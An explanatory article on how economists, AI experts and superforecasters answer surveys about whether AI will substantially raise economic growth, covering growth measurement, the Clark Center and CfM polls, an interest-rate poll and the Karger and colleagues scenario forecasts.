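# What economists say about the chance that AI sharply raises economic growth

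## Growth rates, trends and what counts as an acceleration

Economic growth is the rise in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. In the United States it has averaged about 3% a year since the Second World War, and economists and AI researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence will change that. Since 2023 several organisations have asked panels of economists, and sometimes AI specialists and experienced forecasters, about this. In some polls respondents say whether they agree with a statement about growth, and in others they estimate growth rates and probabilities.

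Published forecasts of faster growth from AI vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios for the world economy. In the most cautious, AI adds 0.12% a year to output for ten years, while in the boldest, which follows the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, output grows by 30% a year from 2028.

### Output, output per person and productivity

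The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP). The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Real Gross Domestic Product*, defines it as the value of the goods and services a nation's economy produces, less the value of those it uses up in production. GDP also equals the sum of consumer spending, private investment, government spending and net exports. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, so it rises only when the economy produces more. "Growth" here means growth in real terms.

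GDP per person is GDP divided by population, so its growth rate is roughly GDP growth minus population growth. If GDP grows by 4% in a year, GDP per person rises by about 2.5% when the population grows by 1.5%, and by about 3.5% when the population grows by only 0.5%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey that asks about total US GDP, points out that the American population grows more slowly now than it did after the war. A return to post-war rates of GDP growth would therefore bring faster growth per person than Americans had then.

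Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists use it as a measure of technical progress, because it rises when the same workers and machines produce more. A standard formula makes the idea exact:

$$Y = A L^{\alpha} K^{1-\alpha}$$

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital and A is TFP. The exponent α is the weight of labour, which *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts at 0.7. Output growth is approximately TFP growth plus 0.7 times labour growth plus 0.3 times capital growth. If labour grows by 0.5% a year, capital by 2.5% and TFP by 1%, output grows by 0.35 + 0.75 + 1, or 2.1%.

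GDP growth can thus speed up while TFP growth does not. A boom in data-centre construction adds to investment, and so to GDP, before anyone has used the new computers to work more productively. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) describes AI investment as a big contributor to American growth that autumn, though a smaller one after subtracting imported equipment. If a model counts AI systems as additional workers, as Erdil and Besiroglu do, L can also grow very fast with A unchanged.

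US TFP growth is slow, and its accelerations are small. Karger and colleagues give a recent five-year average of 0.97% a year for private nonfarm business. They also cite an estimate that the information-technology boom of the late 1990s added 0.65 percentage points to annual TFP growth. A rise in growth from 2% to 3% is an increase of one percentage point, but a 50% increase in the rate.

### Why surveys ask for five-year averages

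Growth over a few months is a poor guide to lasting trends. Statistical agencies usually report a quarter's growth "at an annual rate", meaning how much output would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a whole year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports growth of 4.3% on this basis, so output rose by about 1.1% within the quarter. The annual rate in the previous quarter was 2.2%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts rates of 0.1%, 4% and 0.2% for three of the four quarters of 2025. The bureau also revises its estimates. Its first figure for the third quarter of 2026, published four weeks earlier, was 3.4%.

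A five-year annualized average smooths most of this out. It is the constant yearly rate that would have produced the same total growth over the five years. For the span from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030,

$$g = \left(\frac{\text{real GDP in 2030}}{\text{real GDP in 2025}}\right)^{1/5} - 1$$

Karger and colleagues give their respondents a two-year example of the method. Growth of 2.5% in the first year and 2.9% in the second gives total growth of 5.47%, and a steady 2.70% a year would give the same total.

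Even a five-year average depends on where the five years begin. The recent American figure that Karger and colleagues use as a baseline is 2.39% a year. Their text dates it to 2021–2025, but the notes to their own survey question show that it covers 2020–2024, and the shift of one year makes a large difference. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, output fell by 2.2%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real average of GDP and GDI*, a series that averages GDP with a second measure of output based on incomes. The following year brought a sharp rebound. The yearly rates for 2021 to 2025 in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product*, as published in March 2026, are 6.2%, 2.5%, 2.9%, 2.8% and 2.1%. They compound to about 3.3% a year, because that window keeps the rebound and drops the slump. Leaving out both gives about 2.6% for 2022–2025. (The bureau reopened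 these years for revision in September 2026, as its *Information on 2026 Annual Updates* records, so the last digits may have moved.)

US growth has averaged 3.1% a year since 1947, by Econbrowser's calculation. Karger and colleagues put the average at 4.06% for the post-war boom of 1951–1973, which is the usual American example of sustained fast growth. Growth in single years has varied far more. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product*, which begins in 1930, shows a fall of 12.9% in the worst year and a rise of 18.9% in the best, during mobilisation for the Second World War.

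### Doubling times and explosive growth

Growth compounds, so differences that look small in one year become large over decades. The time an economy takes to double at a constant growth rate g is

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

where g is a decimal (0.025 for 2.5%) and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.9 |
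| 3.5% | 20 years | 2.4 |
| 5.3% | 13 years | 3.6 |
| 10% | 7 years | 11 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 |

If annual growth rose from 2.5% to 3.5%, the economy would be about 27% larger after 25 years than it would have been at 2.5%. That would matter a great deal to a government worried about its debts or pensions, but it would not amount to a new industrial revolution.

The last row shows explosive growth, which is about ten times the recent rate, or roughly 30% a year. The researcher Tom Davidson used the 30% figure for world output in a 2021 report on whether AI could cause such growth. Erdil and Besiroglu use a stricter definition, which requires world output in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries from disasters. If a catastrophe cut world output by 40% and output then grew 50% in a year, the growth rate would exceed 30%, but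 output would still be only 90% of its old peak.

The US economy has not come close to explosive growth in any year since 1930, and its fastest growth in that period came from putting idle workers and factories to use during a war. Those who think explosive growth is possible base their argument on AI that can replace human labour across most of the economy, which would allow investment to expand the workforce.

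### What "acceleration" can mean

A growth acceleration is a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate above its recent trend. The definition doesn't specify how large the rise must be. One person may expect AI to lift American growth from 2.4% to 2.9% a year, while another expects it to reach 30% a year. Both can say that AI will accelerate growth, but after 25 years the economy would be about twice its starting size under the first forecast and about 700 times under the second.

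The definition also doesn't specify which trend to use. Growth of 3% a year would be an acceleration from the 2.4% of 2020–2024 but a slight slowdown from the average since 1947. There is a case for comparing it instead with expected growth without AI, which an ageing population and lower immigration would probably slow. Karger and colleagues report that baseline projections from government agencies and private forecasters typically put US growth at 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. If the baseline is falling, AI could add substantially to growth while the headline rate stays about the same.

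Whether a rise in growth counts as an acceleration also depends on how long it lasts. In one scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, AI raises world output by 7% over ten years, or 0.68% a year, and growth then returns to its old trend. Economists call this a level effect, meaning that the economy stays permanently larger but no longer grows faster. Someone who expected this could forecast higher growth for the 2030s and ordinary growth for the late 2040s without contradiction. A growth forecast therefore has to include its horizon, the date or span of years to which it applies.

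When growth speeds up late in a period, the average for the period understates the growth rate reached by the end. In the Aschenbrenner scenario, growth stays at about 2% until the end of 2026, then reaches 15% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. The average for 2025–2029 is about 15%, half the rate at the end of the period. If the same takeoff began two years later, with growth of 15% in 2029, the average would be about 4.5%, not far above the average during the post-war boom.

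### Medians, percentiles and conditional forecasts

Forecasters can use percentiles to show how uncertain they are about future growth. A forecaster sees a 10% chance that growth will be below their 10th percentile, an even chance that it will be above their 50th percentile, or median, and a 10% chance that it will be above their 90th percentile. For example, a forecaster whose three figures are 1%, 2.5% and 5% sees even odds that growth will exceed 2.5% and an 80% chance that it will be between 1% and 5%.

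These figures don't show how far growth might go beyond 5%. Someone who gives explosive growth a 9% chance can report a 90th percentile of 5% without contradiction. The figures also don't show how bad the worst outcomes might be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, has described a future in which growth stays at 5% a year until everyone dies, so an unremarkable growth forecast can go with an extreme view of AI. Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter −100% at any percentile where they thought human economic activity would have ceased.

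Surveys then take a second median, across people. In the main results of Karger and colleagues, a group's median forecast is the middle one of its members' medians, and its 90th percentile is the middle one of their 90th percentiles. These results also weight the economists to make the sample more representative. A few members with very high forecasts hardly affect either number.

An unconditional forecast, such as "US growth will average 2.7% a year over 2025–2029," takes everything into account, including uncertainty about how fast AI will advance. A conditional forecast, such as "If AI surpasses humans at most tasks by 2030, growth will average 4%," assumes that a stated scenario comes true. A forecaster can make the second forecast without taking a position on whether AI will advance that far.

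An average unconditional forecast is the average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each scenario. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a scenario with 30% growth and otherwise expects growth of around 2.5%. The average is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 2.5, or 5.25%. The median is only slightly above 2.5%, because nine-tenths of the probability still lies on ordinary outcomes, and it would be the same if the fast scenario brought growth of 300%. Karger and colleagues checked each respondent's answers for coherence, for instance that the scenario probabilities summed to one and that the conditional forecasts were consistent with the unconditional one. They invited respondents whose answers failed a check to revise them.

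### Economists, AI specialists and superforecasters

The surveys draw on three kinds of respondent. Economists know the history of growth and the record of earlier technologies, such as how long electricity took to change how factories worked. The profession is broad, though, and Karger and colleagues recruited people who publish on the economics of AI, people who study growth and technical change more generally, and a few very well-known economists.

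AI specialists are closer to the technology. In the same study, the "AI experts" group combines research and engineering staff at AI companies with policy researchers at American think tanks and similar institutions. An engineer who trains models knows different things from an analyst who writes about regulating them, and neither necessarily knows much about national accounts.

Superforecasters are people of any profession with a documented record of very accurate forecasts. The term comes from research on a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched in 2011. Most of the superforecasters Karger and colleagues surveyed had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of that tournament, and the rest had excelled on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Later research found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years,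 which makes luck an unlikely explanation. But their record comes from geopolitical questions, so it is weaker evidence of skill at predicting growth in the late 2040s, for which no one has a record yet.

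## Panels asked whether growth will rise "substantially"

In most polls, economists read a statement about AI and growth and tick "agree", "uncertain" or "disagree", or pick a band of growth rates, which is simpler than giving percentiles. The Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago runs two panels of this kind, one American and one European, with more than 80 economists in total. It polled both about AI and growth in 2023 and again in late 2025.

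### The Clark Center poll of 2023

The first statement in the 2023 poll was that a decade of AI use would bring "a substantial increase" in how fast real income per person grows in America and Western Europe during the following twenty years. That period is about 2033–2053, as Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley pointed out when he agreed with the statement. Panellists also gave their confidence in each vote, published as a figure from 1 to 10.

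The Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth* lists each American vote. Eighteen panellists agreed, nineteen were uncertain, and only William Nordhaus of Yale disagreed. The Center weights the answers by confidence, so the share of an answer k is

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in k} c_i}{\sum_{i} c_i}$$

where c_i is the confidence of panellist i. The sum on top covers those who chose answer k, and the sum below covers everyone who voted. The eighteen who agreed had 79 points of confidence between them, the nineteen who were uncertain had 87, and Nordhaus had 7, which makes 173 in all. The weighted shares are 46% agree, 50% uncertain and 4% disagree. A plain count of heads gives 47%, 50% and 3%, so the weighting hardly changed the result.

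Caroline Hoxby of Stanford voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 10 and explained, "I am confident that this is uncertain." Because votes were weighted by confidence, hers counted as much as the five least confident "agree" votes combined. Without it, "agree" would have led "uncertain" by 48% to 47%. Weighting is easy to justify for people who agree or disagree, because it gives more say to those who know the subject best. It is harder to interpret for "uncertain", where high confidence may mean only that the panellist is sure nobody knows.

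The European panel answered similarly. The 39 votes in its edition of the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth* come to 3% strongly agree, 40% agree, 53% uncertain and 5% strongly disagree. The 5% is a single vote from Nicholas Bloom of Stanford, who reported maximum confidence in his answer.

The statement allowed thirty years for growth to rise, but some panellists seem to have considered only the next ten. Eric Maskin of Harvard expected AI to lead ultimately to a very substantial rise in growth, but voted "uncertain" because this might take more than ten years. He might have agreed with the statement if he had considered the 2040s. Bloom objected that ten years is far too short a time for any big invention to change GDP, and Steven Kaplan of Chicago wrote about the net effect in the next ten years.

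The second statement was that AI's impact on growth would be "substantially bigger" than the internet's over the previous two decades. The American panel voted 20% agree, 69% uncertain and 11% disagree, and the European panel voted 15%, 76% and 9%. More people were uncertain about this statement than the first, which isn't surprising, since economists still dispute how much the internet raised growth. Richard Thaler of Chicago disagreed because, in his view, the internet and the smartphone together had not had much effect on growth. But if the internet added almost nothing, AI would need to add very little to exceed it, so Thaler's premise could equally support agreeing.

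Kaplan and two other Americans, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor of MIT, agreed with the second statement but voted "uncertain" on the first. Their answers are consistent if the internet's effect was small. They are also consistent if "impact" can mean harm, and Acemoglu's comment was about AI slowing growth in emerging economies.

### The poll of late 2025 and its shorter horizon

In late 2025 the Clark Center asked the American panel whether it agreed with a new statement, that "adoption of artificial intelligence" would substantially increase growth "over the next ten years", so by about 2035. It put the same statement to the European panel. The table combines shares calculated from the 2023 votes with the weighted 2025 results in the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*.

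| Panel and date | Period of growth | Strongly agree | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | about 2033–2053 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| Europe, 2023 | about 2033–2053 | 3% | 40% | 53% | 5% (strongly) |
| US, late 2025 | about 2025–2035 | 4% | 42% | 47% | 8% |
| Europe, late 2025 | about 2025–2035 | 2% | 42% | 50% | 6% |

Counting "agree" and "strongly agree" together, support stayed at 46% in the American panel and rose from 42% to 44% in the European one. These figures don't establish that two years of progress in AI left economists' views unchanged, because panellists may have been judging different periods in the two polls. Anyone who thinks a new technology takes a decade or more to spread should find it easier to agree about 2033–2053 than about 2025–2035. Steady support for the more demanding statement could therefore mean that the panels had become more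 optimistic. But if many panellists read the 2023 statement as Maskin apparently did, the steady support suggests that their views changed little.

The membership also changed, and ten of the 45 economists on the American list in late 2025 had not been on it in 2023. Some who stayed changed their answers. Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute, who sits on the European panel, went from "uncertain" to "agree". Acemoglu, whose own estimate of AI's effect on growth is very low, went from "uncertain" to "disagree". He argued that applications able to raise productivity substantially did not exist yet and would take time to perfect and adopt.

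Neither statement gives a baseline for the "increase". In 2023 John Vickers of Oxford agreed, assuming it meant an increase relative to a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona also agreed on that reading, but said it was uncertain whether growth would exceed the rates of past decades. If American growth without AI slowed from 2.4% to 1.8% a year and AI added half a percentage point, growth would be 2.3%. Vickers could then say he had been right to agree, even though growth would be slightly slower than in the recent past.

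The word "income" was also ambiguous. James Stock of Harvard explained in 2025 that his answer was about national income, which includes corporate profits. He was less confident that AI's effect on personal income would be positive.

### How large is "substantial"?

Since September 2022, the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* has defined a "substantial" effect as one "large enough that it would make a difference that matters for the behavior involved". It uses a weaker term, "measurable", for effects whose direction is clear but whose importance experts might dispute.

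This works well enough for many of the Center's usual topics. If the government charges universities a fee for each foreign graduate who takes a first job in the US, the relevant behaviour is hiring, and the effect is substantial if firms hire noticeably fewer of them. But growth in income per person reflects nearly everything people do in an economy, so each panellist has to decide whose behaviour counts. An official projecting the national debt would change the projection for an extra half point of growth, while an investor who expects AI to take over most human work would hardly notice it.

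Blanchard agreed with the statement in 2025 because he thought AI would more likely than not raise productivity growth by half a point or more. He added that output growth might not rise by as much. Half a point is a defensible reading of "substantially", since it is not far below what the information-technology boom of the late 1990s added. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 points and called it significant.

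Others took "substantially" to mean a larger increase. Antonio Fatás of the business school INSEAD thought growth would probably be higher, but not by much, and said the word "substantial" was key. Iván Werning of MIT was sure the effect would be positive but didn't know whether it would be substantial. Fatás and Blanchard may well have expected the same growth rate and disagreed only about whether to call the increase substantial.

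The statement has no upper limit either. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects forecasts from people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to allow for economic doublings in the 2030s, which would mean growth of 100% in a single year. Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years and describe even that as massive. These four and Blanchard could all agree with the statement despite their different forecasts.

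The gap between those answers is large. If growth without AI would be 2% a year, an extra half point would leave the economy about 5% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, while an extra ten points would leave it about two and a half times as large. The 46% of the American panel who agreed in 2025 could include people near both ends of that range. The comments make it unlikely that many were near the top, because no panellist gave a figure above 1.3 points that year, but only Blanchard and Reis gave figures at all.

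Respondents also had to decide how probable an outcome must be before they agreed that it "will" happen. Better-than-even odds were enough for Blanchard. Darrell Duffie of Stanford was uncertain but chose "agree" because income was higher in his median scenario. A panellist with the same beliefs but a stricter threshold could have chosen "uncertain". Panellists with different views also chose "uncertain" in 2023, including Maskin, who expected a very substantial acceleration eventually, and Thaler, who thought a substantial increase seemed unlikely "but who knows?"

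The share of panelists who agree is therefore not the probability of a substantial increase. If every panelist saw a 60% chance of one, 100% might agree. Like a median, the share also doesn't show whether panelists see a small chance of a very large acceleration. An economist who gave explosive growth a 10% chance and otherwise expected no effect from AI would reasonably disagree with the statement, and so would a colleague who gave explosive growth no chance.

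### A band of 4–6% for the world economy

Asking about specific ranges of growth rates should remove some of this vagueness. The Centre for Macroeconomics (CfM) and the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) did this in May 2023, when they asked their joint panel of European economists what recent developments in AI would mean for global economic growth "as they mature over the upcoming decade". Of the 27 who responded, 64% expected AI to raise world growth to 4–6% a year and 36% expected no significant effect (Ilzetzki and Jain 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy*).

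(These percentages can't come from a plain count of 27 people, because 17 of 27 is 63% and 18 is 67%. Sixteen votes against nine would fit exactly, so perhaps two of the panellists had no opinion.)

The result is not clearly more optimistic than the Clark Center's, because the band covers both small and large increases in growth. Ilzetzki and Jain put average world growth over the past few decades at 4%, the bottom of the band, so an economist who expected AI to add a tenth of a point belonged in the same category as one who expected two points. At 6% growth the world economy would double in 12 years, compared with 18 years at 4%. Robert Kollmann of the Université Libre de Bruxelles thought AI unlikely to change the long-run trend but able to boost growth by around "0.5", which would give 4.5%, inside the band.

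The size of the acceleration also depends on the 4% baseline, which is on the high side. If recent world growth is nearer 3%, the rate implied by the usual definition of explosive growth, reaching even the bottom of the band requires an extra percentage point of growth a year. Panellists who had 3% in mind were endorsing a much bigger change than those who accepted 4%.

Ilzetzki and Jain name only the two answers that drew votes, which add up to 100%, so it is unclear whether respondents could choose a band above 4–6%. If they could, nobody did, which would be informative even with a panel this small. If 4–6% was the top option, a respondent who expected 10% had to choose it or not answer. Without the list of options, the result is good evidence that most of the panel expected AI to help growth, but weak evidence that none of them expected a much larger effect.

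On a second question, about unemployment in high-income countries, 63% of the panel expected AI to have no effect and 27% expected an increase. Those who expected no effect were probably not picturing the wholesale replacement of human labour on which the case for explosive growth rests. This inference is loose, since the amount of work can fall without unemployment rising. Michael Wickens of Cardiff and York, for instance, expected shorter hours and more leisure with the same number of jobs.

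Many of the panellists had little confidence in their own answers. Reis wrote that "not confident" was the most relevant part of his answer. By late 2025 he was willing to give the Clark Center a range, though still with very large confidence bands.

### The Financial Times survey of October 2026

On October 18, 2026, the *Financial Times* published a survey of 94 economists in Asia, the US and Europe under the headline "Global economy set for AI-driven surge, FT survey suggests". Of these, 54% expected AI to significantly raise growth and productivity in many or almost all of the G20 economies over the next ten years, according to *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an analysis for the Chinese business site Huxiu. Most did not expect lasting mass unemployment. *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業* (2026), by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, contrasts this very optimistic assessment with earlier warnings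 that AI poses profound risks to society.

The 54% measures how widely economists expect the gains to spread. An economist who expected AI to add 0.3 percentage points to growth in each of the G20 economies, and considered that significant, would be among the 54%. An economist who expected it to add five points in the US and China and nothing anywhere else would not be, although that forecast implies far more growth for the world as a whole. "Significant" is also as vague as the Clark Center's "substantial", and the word "surge" in the headline suggests large gains, though the 54% figure doesn't measure their size.

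The recent weakness of productivity makes a modest reading of "substantially" plausible. According to World Bank figures, global productivity growth slowed from about 1.4% a year in the 2000s to 1.1% in the 2010s, and is projected to be about 0.8% in the 2020s without major technological change. An extra half a percentage point would nearly restore the pace of the 2000s. Many economists would call that significant, though it would be far below the growth that Amodei describes.

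The result doesn't continue the Clark Center's series, because the respondents, places and wording all differ. An earlier *Financial Times* survey isn't comparable either. Semafor's *Economists expect AI to boost US productivity* (2026) reports that only 21% of the survey's 183 respondents thought America's productivity advantage over the rest of the world would shrink, but a country can keep its lead whether productivity is growing quickly everywhere or hardly at all.

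### What the interest-rate poll implies about growth

Economists' answers to questions about inflation and interest rates can also indicate what growth they expect. In February 2026, just after President Trump nominated Kevin Warsh to chair the Federal Reserve, the *Financial Times* and the Clark Center ran a snap poll of a separate panel of macroeconomists on Warsh's stated positions (*FTxBooth*, 2026). Warsh had called AI the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes and argued that it would let the Fed cut rates without causing inflation.

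The Clark Center (2026) asked economists how "the AI boom" would affect PCE inflation and the neutral real interest rate over the next two years. PCE inflation is the Fed's preferred measure of rising consumer prices, and the neutral real interest rate is the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back. Forty-five economists answered the inflation question, and 44 answered the interest rate question.

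GlobeSt reports that 58% expected an effect on inflation of no more than 0.2 percentage points. Another 24% expected a modest rise of up to half a point, 4% expected a larger one, and 13% expected inflation to fall by more than 0.2 points. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Kevin Warsh Is Wrong'*, 56% expected little effect on the neutral rate and 32% expected a slightly higher rate. The economists gave these answers soon after strong data on American productivity, which had grown at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook* notes this growth and raises the question of whether it was a lasting shift or a blip.

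The neutral rate matters here because theory ties it to expected growth. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and firms that expect fast growth want to invest. With more borrowers and fewer savers, the real interest rate has to rise until the two balance. The standard textbook version is

$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience to consume, and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. The parameter θ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to feast and famine, and economists often take values of about 1 to 2.

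If θ is 1, each extra point of expected growth raises the real rate by one point, so an expected effect of less than 0.2 points on the neutral rate implies less than 0.2 points of extra growth. If θ is 2, it implies less than 0.1 points. If households and investors came to expect growth ten points higher, the neutral rate should rise by ten points or more. Fed officials have reasoned similarly. Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) quotes the Fed governor Michael Barr, who thought the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason for lowering rates. The 32% who foresaw a slightly higher neutral rate therefore gave the answer that best fits a growth acceleration, although it went against Warsh's case for lower interest rates.

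The calculation is limited because the formula depends on what the public expects. A macroeconomist might foresee rapid growth in the 2030s but doubt that households and investors would expect it by 2028. Higher saving can also hide the effect, because it pushes the neutral rate down while faster growth pushes it up. Saving would rise if AI made workers afraid for their jobs, or if it moved income towards rich people who save a large share of it.

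The inflation answers are even weaker evidence about growth, because a large AI boom could leave inflation about where it was. Building data centres raises demand and so prices, while higher productivity lowers costs. Robert Barbera of Johns Hopkins thought AI might bring either a booming economy or a financial crisis, and a forecaster who averaged those two outcomes might well give a small number. The poll is decent evidence that few of these macroeconomists expected a large acceleration in growth that the public would already foresee by early 2028. It is compatible with Blanchard's half point arriving gradually over ten years, and it is very weak evidence about the 2040s.

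## Median forecasts: the joint study of economists, AI experts and superforecasters

The most detailed evidence on what economists expect comes from a survey that Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents gave growth rates and probabilities, which are more precise than the word "substantial" in the Clark Center's polls. Economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered the same questions. Each respondent also made separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, so the survey measures how much extra growth they expected from more capable systems.

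### How the survey worked

The final sample contains 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Of the economists, 43 belong to the group that studies growth and technical change and 24 to the group that works on the economics of AI. Only two come from the group of very well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates and members of the Clark Center's American panel. Of the AI experts, 27 come from industry and 25 from policy research. Slightly fewer people gave usable answers about GDP, including 66 of the 69 economists for the late 2020s.

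The questionnaire, which also covered jobs, incomes, wealth and government policy, took about eight hours on average. The researchers paid economists and AI experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours of work, and superforecasters $60 an hour. Members of the public received a flat $30, or $40 in later batches. The researchers also offered prizes for the best written explanations, including ten of $500 for the economists and AI experts, but did not pay anyone for accurate forecasts.

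The researchers ran their coherence checks on everyone's answers, but invited only economists, AI experts and superforecasters to revise theirs. Some of the answers that failed were logically inconsistent, such as an unconditional forecast of 5% growth from someone who expected 2%, 3% and 4% in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. If a respondent left an error of this kind uncorrected, the researchers dropped that person's forecasts for the outcome and period in question. They did not exclude anyone for any other fault.

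Other answers were merely unusual, such as a forecast that faster AI progress would slow growth. The researchers also emailed any respondent who forecast GDP growth above 30% a year, to check for typing errors, but the respondent could keep the forecast.

This process slightly lowered some forecasts. The economists' median for the late 2020s in the rapid scenario fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and the superforecasters' median for the late 2040s fell from 4.5% to 4.0%. The economists' unconditional medians stayed at 2.5%.

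### The question about GDP

Respondents forecast the annualized percentage change in US real GDP over two periods, from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030 and from the beginning of 2045 to the beginning of 2050. For each period, they gave an unconditional forecast and a forecast for each AI scenario. They gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, but only the 50th percentile for the slow and moderate scenarios.

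Nobody made a forecast for 2030–2044, so the answers don't show whether a forecaster expects a boom that fades by 2045 or no boom at all.

### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student but rarely solves difficult research problems. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and it can plan and book a week's family holiday. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, but they are slower than most people and occasionally need help.

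In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days, and could replace nearly all of a company's customer service staff. Automated laboratories rapidly improve solar cells but make no revolutionary inventions. AI writes novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It completes years of research in days, weeks or months, and produces advances such as cures for individual patients' cancers. No freelance programmer can outperform it. It can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the book contract, while other AI agents run the publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can repair the plumbing and wash the dishes at the same time in any home in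 the world.

For the rapid scenario to come true, AI must be able to do these things about as reliably as human professionals, and for no more than a professional would earn in the same time, but it need not be doing them across the economy. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or the work of integrating new systems could delay adoption. A respondent could therefore be certain that the scenario would come true and still forecast ordinary growth.

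The growth forecasts for 2025–2029 cover a period that ends at the start of 2030, almost a year before the date the scenarios describe. Even in the rapid scenario, AI might not surpass people at most tasks until after that period, so these forecasts concern growth leading up to that point.

The 2045–2049 period leaves businesses about fifteen years to adopt the technology, but the scenarios don't specify how AI develops after 2030. A forecaster might assume that AI progress speeds up after 2030, and so predict rapid growth for the late 2040s even in the slow scenario.

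### How likely is each scenario?

Respondents imagined a panel of AI specialists and economists meeting at the end of 2030 to choose the scenario that best matched the world. They then estimated the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most popular choice. The table gives the average probability for each group.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
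| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

On average, economists saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress and AI experts a 62% chance, according to Karger and colleagues. The economists therefore can't have forecast low growth because they doubted the technology much more than the AI experts in this sample did. Superforecasters were the most sceptical about the rapid scenario, and the public was the least.

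The 14% is the probability that a panel would choose the rapid scenario over the other two, not the share of panellists who would choose it. Respondents read that experts in an earlier survey had expected about 22% of such a panel to pick the rapid scenario. Those experts had expected 48% to pick the moderate scenario, which would normally win with that lead. A respondent who accepted the 22% could therefore reasonably give the rapid scenario less than a 22% chance of winning.

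Expectations about AI may have risen while the survey was running. Karger and colleagues compare their results with those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The Institute asked the panel about the same scenarios in February 2026, and the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study. The two samples contain different economists, so timing may explain only part of the difference.

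### The growth forecasts

The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth. Where respondents also gave percentiles, the figures in brackets are the group's median 10th and 90th percentiles.

| Group | Period | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2025–2029 | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) |
| AI experts | 2025–2029 | 2.5% (1.2–4.4) | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) |
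| Superforecasters | 2025–2029 | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) |
| Public | 2025–2029 | 2.4% (1.0–3.9) | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) |
| Economists | 2045–2049 | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2045–2049 | 3.0% (1.2–5.3) | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2045–2049 | 2.5% (1.0–5.0) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
| Public | 2045–2049 | 3.0% (1.0–5.0) | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

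(The public's unconditional median for 2045–2049 is 2.8% among people who gave usable forecasts for both periods.)

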